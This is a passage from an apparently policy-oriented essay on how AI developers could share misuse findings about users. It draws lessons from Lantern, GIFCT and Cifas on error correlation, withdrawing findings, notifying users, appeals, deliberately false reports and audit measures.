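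If misuse classifiers shared errors to the same degree, the second tool in the running example would repeat about 15% of the first tool's mistakes instead of 2%, and the finding would be 71% likely to be right instead of 95%. Choosing between responses is a different task from detecting misuse, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Using a different company's model doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no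 public connection between them.

For a finding about a user, a different type of evidence, such as payment records or the user's own messages, is probably worth more than another model's reading of the same summary. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models had little correlation with errors by small open models (0.07, compared with 0.44 among the leading models). But adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%, and a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

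Like an outside specialist, the recipient's investigator should read the evidence before she sees the sender's conclusion.

### What Lantern, GIFCT and Cifas require

Companies in other fields already share findings on a large scale. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, through which companies exchange signals about online child sexual exploitation. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) keeps a database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a copy of a file without receiving the file. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database, where banks, insurers and phone companies record suspected fraud.

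The membership and volume figures below come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) and Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026).

| | Lantern | GIFCT hash database | Cifas National Fraud Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 31 companies | 39 in GIFCT, not all of which use the database | Nearly 800 |
| Added in 2025 | 983,602 signals | About 123,500 hashes, for a total of 2.4 million | More than 444,000 cases |
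| Recipient's duty | Review each signal and act only on breaches of its own rules | Decide under its own rules | Investigate further before rejecting anyone |
| Published evidence of errors | Number of deleted signals, without reasons | Members' feedback on about 2% of hashes (2024) | Complaints to an ombudsman |

Lantern requires a person to review a signal before a company uploads it, and each recipient must review it again. This second review can reveal more than the sender knew. When Meta shared signals about a suspected abuse network, the payments company Block used them to identify 18 accounts on its own service, which it closed and reported to the authorities.

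But at one minute per signal, a company would need about nine full-time reviewers to read all of the 2025 signals. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's risks to human rights before its launch, warned that legal pressure might lead companies to act on signals automatically. It also warned that signals lose context when companies share them, which could make mistaken bans more likely.

The Tech Coalition's figures don't show how often this happens. Members took action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 after receiving signals, down from 102,082 in the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though they shared more signals. Reporting outcomes is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition cautions that the totals depend partly on how companies track them. If a company closed an innocent user's account, the total would count that as a success. Less than 1% of the 2025 signals were account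 information. Most were web addresses and hashes, which a recipient can check more easily than a claim about a person.

At GIFCT, adding a hash doesn't remove anything from another member's platform. Members can record whether they agree with a hash, and everyone taking part can see their answers. GIFCT (2025) reported that only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024. Nearly all of it was agreement, but members chose which hashes to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%. Asking two members to judge a random sample of the original files would give GIFCT much better evidence.

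### The errors that Cifas's appeals exposed

Far more is known about mistakes at Cifas, because people can take their case to an outside body. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* allow a member to record someone only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that fraud took place and clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The conduct must also fit a defined type of case, and the member must normally have refused or closed the product because of the fraud.

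Companies don't always meet this standard. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5984856* concerns Miss P, who left her university address off two applications to HSBC. The bank recorded her for application fraud in March 2023 and again in March 2024 because she had a defaulted debt at that address. She found out in May 2025, after having trouble opening accounts elsewhere. The ombudsman pointed out that she had also defaulted on a debt at the address she did give, so leaving out the university address would have hidden very little. HSBC had to remove both records and pay her £200.

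The Guardian covered a case in which TSB wrongly recorded a fraud victim as a fraudster and Santander then closed the person's accounts, according to a summary on a consumer forum (Nebulous2, 2025, *Banks and fraud markers*).

*Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, reported that the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31% of such complaints. Cifas replied that the number of overturned cases was extremely low compared with the 409,000 its members recorded in 2022. If 31% of the 1,155 complaints were upheld, about 360 would succeed, equal to less than 0.1% of the cases recorded in 2022.

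The true error rate is probably higher. Companies don't have to tell people that they have filed a record about them, and someone who doesn't know about a record can't dispute it. Many records also accuse nobody, since more than half of the cases in 2025 were identity fraud, in which the person named is usually the victim. Cifas's errors are visible because an ombudsman looks for them, so the lack of similar cases from Lantern and GIFCT isn't evidence that their members make fewer mistakes.

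Cifas's rules are also unclear on whether a recipient may reject an application because of a match alone. Its *Information for Consumers* states that members must not do this. But in a guest post for Cifas (2018), an analyst at a fraud-prevention company welcomed a new rule that let members decline applicants automatically. The rules may have changed since then. If members can still decline automatically, they can skip the check that would catch a sender's mistake.

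AI developers could copy Cifas's separate service for unproven leads. Under Cifas's *Intelligence Service Legitimate Interests Assessment*, a member can use such a report to look for its own evidence, but not to justify refusing or dismissing anyone. On the same terms, a developer could share a finding that is 30% likely to be right, without waiting until it is sure or implying that the user is guilty.

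### Withdrawing a finding

Suppose five weeks after sharing the virus record, the first developer learns that three of the twelve linked accounts belong to a university laboratory. The reseller had stolen the laboratory's card details. The developer should issue version 2 of the record, which withdraws those three accounts, explains why and keeps the other nine.

Deleting the three accounts would still leave the error in the systems of any company that had already copied them. Deletion can also make mistakes impossible to count. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, and the Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each signal and the date of removal, which protects privacy but doesn't show how many removals corrected a mistake. A developer could also keep the reason for a withdrawal without keeping the personal details.

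Only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can remove it. That prevents one member from erasing another's evidence, but it leaves a wrong signal in place if the uploader is slow or disagrees. Other members should at least be able to mark a finding as disputed, with a note that every recipient can see.

The sender also needs a list of everyone who received the finding, including companies that got it from another recipient. If five companies each have a 95% chance of acting on a withdrawal notice, there is a 23% chance that at least one won't. Each recipient should confirm that it has processed the notice, and the sender should follow up with those that haven't.

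An expiry date limits the damage when a notice gets lost. A wrong account record that expires after 90 days does much less harm than one that lasts six years, the maximum at Cifas. When a record expires, the recipient should stop using it for new decisions and check whether any existing ban depends on it alone.

To reverse a ban, the recipient restores the account and removes any mark that makes its software treat the user as high-risk. It also tells anyone it shared the finding with. If it trained a classifier on the finding, it should remove the example before the next training run and recheck accounts the classifier has flagged since.

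The recipient should lift the ban unless an investigator found misuse in the conversations themselves. The recipient's own tool also flagged the account, but that flag was convincing only in combination with the first developer's finding. In the running example, one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. Without the first developer's finding, a flag from a tool with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate raises the chance of harm only to about one in 2,200.

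Correcting an error also requires the original evidence. GIFCT lets members remove a hash when they no longer have the file behind it, since their retention periods differ. Otherwise, the hash could stay in use after the file needed to check it was gone. Cifas requires its members to be able to retrieve the evidence for a record, which is the better rule for findings about people. Evidence should be kept for exactly as long as the finding.

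### Telling the user

Legal rights of access help only users who think to ask, so a developer should normally tell users when it acts on a finding about them. The main argument against this is that it would also warn real attackers. If the reseller learns that the developer linked its accounts through payment details, it will use different cards next time. If it learns that two companies compared records, it may stop sending one company the requests that the other refused.

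This argument is strong while an investigation is under way and the user can still log in, but much weaker after a ban, because the ban itself alerts the user. The operator of the biology platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days. A notice that leaves out how the company detected the misuse gives such an operator little extra help.

When a developer closes an account, it can tell the account holder what kind of conduct was involved and roughly when it happened, whether another company's information contributed, and how to appeal. If the developer needs to delay this notice, someone outside the investigation should approve the delay and set an end date, because a temporary delay without one could become permanent. Cifas may similarly withhold data held in its intelligence service for a time to protect an investigation, sometimes without confirming that it has done so.

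Sometimes the developer should ask the user for an explanation before it shares anything. In *DRN-5604318*, the Financial Ombudsman Service criticised HSBC for recording a customer without first giving him a chance to explain. A developer could ask the user in the virus case which institution is overseeing the work, then call that institution's biosafety office. An attacker might lie, but a specific answer is easy to check. Asking makes less sense if someone appears to be planning a shooting and people could die because of the delay.

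An appeal works only if the recipient can reverse its ban and the sender can correct the finding. Whichever company receives the appeal should forward it so that the user doesn't have to pursue each company separately. At Cifas, people complain first to the member that recorded them, then to Cifas and then to the ombudsman. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, companies have 15 working days to answer a complaint or explain that they need up to 35 days.

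The outside stage matters because companies can be reluctant to admit mistakes. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5919264*, a man gave HSBC lists of accounts that someone had opened in his name, and confirmation from other businesses that he was a victim of identity theft. HSBC reviewed this but refused to remove his fraud marker. The ombudsman provisionally sided with him. An outside reviewer for AI developers could read the full evidence in confidence, even when the user can't see it.

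### Deliberately false findings

Some false findings are intentional. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* describes how an unknown actor slightly altered legitimate files and flagged them to VirusTotal in 2012 and 2013. Antivirus programs then began blocking legitimate software. Former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that their company had sabotaged rivals this way. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied the allegation.

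AI developers could also mislead their rivals, but an outsider can plant a false finding without access to the sharing system. Someone trying to harm a virologist could open an account in her name and ask for dangerous pathogen recipes. The developer's finding would describe the account accurately but name the wrong person. Lipson reports a similar fraud against small businesses, in which scammers accuse the seller of fraud to get a refund and keep the goods.

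AI makes convincing false reports easier to produce, so good writing and plenty of detail are poor evidence that a finding is genuine. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, notes in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors increasingly use AI to abuse legal tools such as copyright takedown notices.

The best defence against a wrong finding is to ask the sender for a claim that the recipient can test. The recipient can't check a report that says only that a user is dangerous, but if it says the user pasted four refused requests into the recipient's model on October 12, the recipient can look for them. To catch impersonation, the recipient can check whether the account's age, payment details and usual location fit the person named.

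A member's record also helps others judge its new findings. If 88% of members' findings are normally right, an honest member would get five or more of its first ten wrong only about once in 270 times. A member with that record may be acting in bad faith or may just have a poor classifier, and either way the others should stop relying on its findings until they know why. A patient attacker could send a hundred accurate findings before a false one, so any finding that would cut off an important customer or a whole institution needs a careful check regardless of who sent it.

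The organisers of a sharing system can also test recipients, much as the antivirus experiments did. With the members' general consent, they could create harmless accounts at several companies, circulate a false finding about those accounts and count how many companies ban the accounts or report the finding as confirmed. Because the organisers control the accounts, no real user would suffer.

### What an auditor could measure

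An auditor who wanted to judge a sharing system could start with these measures:

- The share of received findings that recipients confirmed, contradicted or never checked, based on a random sample.
- The share of confirmations that rest on the recipient's own evidence. If this is low, a high confirmation rate may only show that companies copy one another.
- The share of planted false findings that recipients acted on.
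- The time from the discovery of an error until the last recipient confirmed the withdrawal, and until the last wrongly banned user got their account back. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
- The number of expired or withdrawn findings that still support a ban.
- The share of affected users who received notice, how many appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited.
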